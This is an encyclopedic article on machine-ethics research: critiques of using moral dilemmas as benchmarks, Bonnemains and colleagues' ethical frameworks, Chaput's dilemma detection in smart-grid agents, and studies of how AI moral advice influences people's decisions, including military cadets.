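LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, criticizes the 2018 article's use of dilemmas and objects to researchers who use them to check whether a machine behaves ethically. In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset and a measure of performance on it. Dilemmas have no agreed answers, so researchers may use survey responses instead, such as those from the Moral Machine, an online game about whom a self-driving car should spare. A good score on such a benchmark shows only that the machine agrees with average opinion.

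LaCroix calls the use of dilemmas for verification a category mistake. LaCroix's examples include a remark by Bonnemains and colleagues that it "seems legitimate" to start from classic dilemmas when designing automated ethical judgement.

The criticism applies only partly to Bonnemains and his co-authors. They say that these cases have no truly right answer, and they do not score their model against one. They also call the Moral Machine's categories of people, such as athletic or obese, "obviously biased". They mainly use dilemmas to show how ethical frameworks differ, and LaCroix accepts that some uses of dilemmas in machine ethics are appropriate.

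Bonnemains and his co-authors refined their frameworks using various dilemmas, including the trolley cases and the drone dilemma, and then tested the frameworks on the same cases. Plausible judgements on these cases are therefore weak evidence that the model would handle an unfamiliar one. Bonnemains and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply to LaCroix.

### When the frameworks disagree

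Because each framework fails in some situations, Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that a machine needs to consider several. They do not say how it should decide when the frameworks conflict. In 2016, they drew a diagram in which the frameworks' judgements lead to a single decision, but they gave no procedure for that step.

Voting is one of the methods they left for future work. The published judgements on the drone dilemma are enough to try a simple version, in which each framework casts one vote for every decision it finds acceptable:

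| | EachForOne | OneForEach |
|---|---|---|
| With the field ranking | Tie, 2–2 | Interposing wins, 2–1 |
| Without the field ranking | Pursuing the goal wins, 2–1 | Tie, 1–1 |

The vote can favour either decision or neither, depending on two settings the authors leave open. Requiring unanimity would rule out both decisions in all four cases. A priority order among the frameworks, like the one Cointe and colleagues gave their agent, could break the first tie. The drone would interpose itself if utilitarian ethics ranked above double effect, and pursue its goal if the order were reversed.

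## From judging machine to adviser: recognising dilemmas, giving reasons and testing people's responses

The 2018 model evaluates decisions for an agent that has already recognised that it is in a dilemma. A drone on a mission makes many routine choices, but it has no way to identify which of them call for ethical reasoning or a question to its operator. The ETHICAA partners included perceiving dilemmas among their framework's functions, and Bonnemains took up the problem in his 2019 thesis, which has "dilemma identification" in its title.

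### Recognising a dilemma

In a 2019 proposal for a follow-up project, ONERA described the earlier thesis as a formalism for identifying and describing moral dilemmas and judging the possible decisions.

In his thesis, Bonnemains defines a dilemma as a situation with at least two possible decisions, each unsatisfactory either by nature or because of its consequences. Rémy Chaput quotes this definition in *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, a chapter of a later doctoral thesis on machines that learn moral behaviour. Chaput adds that Bonnemains formalised the definition and wrote about regret, the sense that another choice would have served some value better.

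This wording fits the switch dilemma better than the earlier definition, which required an overridden principle. All three frameworks accept moving the switch, but doing so still kills someone, so its consequences are unsatisfactory in the ordinary sense.

Whether a machine finds a dilemma depends on what counts as unsatisfactory, though. Almost every decision has some drawback, so a machine that counted them all would find dilemmas almost everywhere. Chaput ran into a version of this problem when adapting the definition.

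### Detecting dilemmas by learning

Chaput's test case is a smart grid, an electricity network in which software agents manage consumption for individual users. The agents use reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive rewards and gradually estimate how good each action is in each situation. The reward is usually a single number, which can hide a moral conflict. Suppose one action scores 0.5 on each of two moral values, while another scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Both average 0.5, so an agent that received only the averages might choose between them at random.

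Chaput's agents therefore keep a separate score for each moral value. The smart grid has four values, including environmental sustainability and inclusiveness. During training, an agent always picks the action it has tried least often, so that it does not later treat a poorly tested action as a real alternative.

Chaput first called an action unsatisfactory if another action scored higher on at least one value. Both actions in the example are unsatisfactory in this sense, since choosing either means regretting the value that the other would have served better. In formal terms, action x dominates action y if

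xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every value i, and xⱼ > yⱼ for at least one value j

The actions that no other action dominates make up the Pareto front. If the front contains more than one action, the situation is a dilemma.

In Chaput's first experiments, every situation was a dilemma. A tiny advantage on one value is enough to keep an action on the Pareto front. For example, an action that scores 0.9 on all four values does not dominate one that scores 0.900001 on the first and 0 on the others. Adding more values makes such cases more common.

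Chaput's solution was to let each user set a threshold ζᵢ, between 0 and 1, for every moral value. An action a is acceptable if

Q(a)ᵢ / Qᵗʰᵉᵒʳʸ(a)ᵢ ≥ ζᵢ for every value i

Here Q(a)ᵢ is the action's learned score, and Qᵗʰᵉᵒʳʸ(a)ᵢ is the score it would have if it had always earned the maximum reward. The division is necessary because scores grow with training, so a score of 6 is good if the maximum is 7 but mediocre if it is 11. A situation is now a dilemma if no action on the Pareto front is acceptable.

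Suppose a user sets the thresholds at 0.8 and 0.75, and the two available actions have ratios of (0.9, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.9). Each action misses one threshold, so the agent identifies a dilemma and must ask the user. If the user lowers both thresholds to 0.7, the dilemma disappears and the agent chooses without asking. Chaput considers this an advantage because people differ in how much they want to delegate.

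It also changes what counts as a dilemma. A choice between two acceptable actions is no longer a dilemma, however much the values they serve differ. A situation can now be a dilemma without any conflict of values, if the action that is best on every value still misses a threshold.

Asking the user at every step would defeat the purpose of automation, so the agent reuses earlier answers in similar situations. Deciding which situations are similar was difficult. One automatic method produced 1,826 groups in 10,000 steps, and 55% of them occurred only once. A clustering algorithm also failed because it kept creating new groups.

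Chaput then gave the task to the users. When the agent meets an unfamiliar dilemma, the user chooses an action and sets upper and lower bounds for everything the agent observes, such as the time or comfort level. The agent repeats that action whenever a later dilemma falls within all the bounds. Chaput also removed near-duplicate actions, which left the user with about four to six options instead of as many as 20.

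Chaput's agent asks the user to settle the conflict that Bonnemains and his co-authors left open when their frameworks disagree. But the user need not have a reason that others could examine. The Toulouse researchers wanted the machine to supply reasons, and ONERA next proposed a project on this.

### Why a verdict needs reasons

Tessier and Saurel were to supervise the new thesis. ONERA argued in its proposal that operators and designers need to understand the program's judgements in order to compare them, above all when the ethical frameworks judge the same decision differently or when a single framework gives several decisions the same judgement. Both occur in the footbridge dilemma, where the frameworks disagree about pushing the man and the Doctrine of Double Effect rejects both options.

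The drone dilemma shows how giving a reason can help an operator assess a program's judgement. An operator told only that double effect forbids the drone to shield the civilians might think that shielding them would endanger someone else. If the program adds that the reason is that the drone's own destruction would be used as a means, an operator who regards the drone as expendable can dismiss the objection.

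The 2018 model by Bonnemains and colleagues could already identify the rule that a decision breaks. The new project was meant to turn such results into justifications relevant to a person. ONERA intended the justifications for designers writing the robot's decision algorithm and for operators resolving a disagreement with the machine during a mission.

The doctoral student would add ethical frameworks to the model, study how programs generate justifications and arguments, and develop a way to construct and present them. Experiments would follow, with participants acting as robot operators. It is unclear whether anyone carried out the project.

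ONERA did not specify what the experiments would measure. A justification might make participants more likely to follow a recommendation without helping them understand the dilemma any better, so a useful test would also check whether they can tell a good justification from a bad one.

### The 2024 brain-imaging experiment

Bonnemains later worked on an experiment by Fabre and colleagues on how moral arguments from a machine affect people's decisions. Participants faced sacrificial dilemmas, in which saving some people requires harming others. They decided by themselves in one run and received utilitarian or deontological arguments from AI advisers in another.

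The researchers recorded brain activity with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the scalp to track changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain.

The advisers significantly influenced the participants. When the arguments were deontological rather than utilitarian, people took longer to respond, made fewer utilitarian decisions and showed less activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front of the brain involved in deliberate control.

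Fabre and colleagues explain these results by emotion and self-image. They suggest that deontological arguments from a machine changed how participants appraised their emotional response to the dilemmas. Participants then became less utilitarian, supposedly because they did not want to seem more cold-blooded than a machine. (The abstract has "less cold-blooded", which contradicts the rest of the explanation and is probably a slip.)

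This explanation goes well beyond the measurements. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is active in many kinds of task, so a drop in its activity does not reveal a particular feeling or motive. Longer response times are also ambiguous. People may slow down because an argument troubles them or because it is harder to follow. A wish not to seem colder than a machine should matter less when the adviser is human, but testing that requires giving people the same arguments from human and machine advisers.

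### The same advice from a person or a machine

Wolff (2026) made this comparison in four studies, reported in *What Should (A)I Do?*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg. In the first, 1,168 people, mostly students, considered nine dilemmas, three of which had no moral content. One group received advice labelled as coming from an AI, another received the same advice labelled as coming from a human moral expert, and a control group received none. Each piece of advice recommended an option and gave a short deontological or utilitarian explanation.

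Deontological advice made deontological choices more likely, while utilitarian advice had little effect. The adviser's label made no meaningful difference to either result.

Like Fabre and colleagues, Wolff found that deontological arguments made people less utilitarian, but the effect was about as strong when people thought the arguments came from a human. This counts against Fabre and colleagues' explanation. Wolff suggests instead that people readily accept advice that agrees with common moral norms, which accounts for the result without any rivalry between people and machines. However, Wolff did not measure brain activity, and the two studies used different advice, so a concern for self-image could still have played some part in the 2024 experiment.

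In Wolff's design, ChatGPT wrote all the advice, including the advice attributed to the human expert. This is the right way to isolate the effect of the label, but it leaves open whether advice written by people would persuade differently.

Wolff's other studies extended the comparison to everyday dilemmas, conflicting advisers and people who had already made up their minds. Altruistic and egoistic advice both changed everyday decisions. When an AI and a human disagreed, participants based their decisions on the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed. People who had already decided often changed their answer when the advice opposed it, particularly if they had made a utilitarian choice in a sacrificial dilemma. None of these studies found a meaningful difference between AI and human advisers.

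### Military cadets and longer acquaintance

Wolff's participants met their adviser only in a survey, but Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work with an adviser for three months in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21.

The cadets then faced a war dilemma with five options. These ranged from saving all the civilians and sacrificing all the soldiers, with about six million deaths, to saving all the soldiers and sacrificing all the civilians, with about four million. The cadets chose once without advice, again after their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and a third time after the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths.

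After the first recommendation, just under half of each group changed their answers (20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one). After the opposite recommendation, 28 of these 30 cadets changed their answers again. Slightly more than half of the 30 returned to their original answers. About a third of all the cadets gave final answers that were more protective of civilians than their first, and only one gave a less protective answer.

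The near-identical rates agree with Wolff's result, although a moderate difference could go undetected in groups this small. The effect of utilitarian advice fits less well with Wolff's first study, where such advice had little effect. The five-point scale may partly explain this, because a cadet could move one step towards the adviser's position without fully accepting it. One cadet described settling for the "next best option" because killing only civilians would be monstrous.

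The second shift is hard to interpret because the advice to protect civilians always came last. It may have worked because it was the most recent or because it matched what most cadets already believed. Many argued that soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians had not.

### Trust, influence and responsibility

Several cadets with a robot adviser doubted that a computer could understand morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet the robot changed the minds of the same proportion of cadets as the human adviser did. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four studies, with more than 2,600 participants, in which Simon Myers and Jim Everett also found that people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, even when the advice was the same. Utilitarian advice increased this distrust.

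These findings are compatible with Wolff's because a machine can influence people who do not trust it. An operator may say that a machine has no moral authority and still move towards its recommendation. In experiments by Krügel and colleagues that Wolff reviews, ChatGPT's advice shifted people's moral choices whether or not it came with a justification, and participants underestimated its influence.

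This complicates ONERA's plan to help operators by giving them reasons. If advice can change a decision with or without a justification, an operator's agreement with the machine doesn't show that the justification persuaded the operator. The cadets heard one side and then the other, and many of them followed each in turn. Tossell and colleagues recommend that advisers instead present competing values at the same time and leave room for reflection. Bonnemains and his co-authors made a similar suggestion in 2018, which was to show operators arguments for and against each decision.

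An experiment with cadets as drone operators comes closest to ONERA's own setting. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), the cadets decided whether to attack on a simulated battlefield, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They did this without AI support, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it does not show whether a person would have had the same effect.

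The cadets also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI, although an indirect measure showed a stronger sense of control in the morally difficult cases. Participants in Wolff's first study similarly felt less responsible after receiving advice, but only in the less severe dilemmas. The drone experiment suggests that an adviser meant to help operators take responsibility for their choices could make them feel less responsible.
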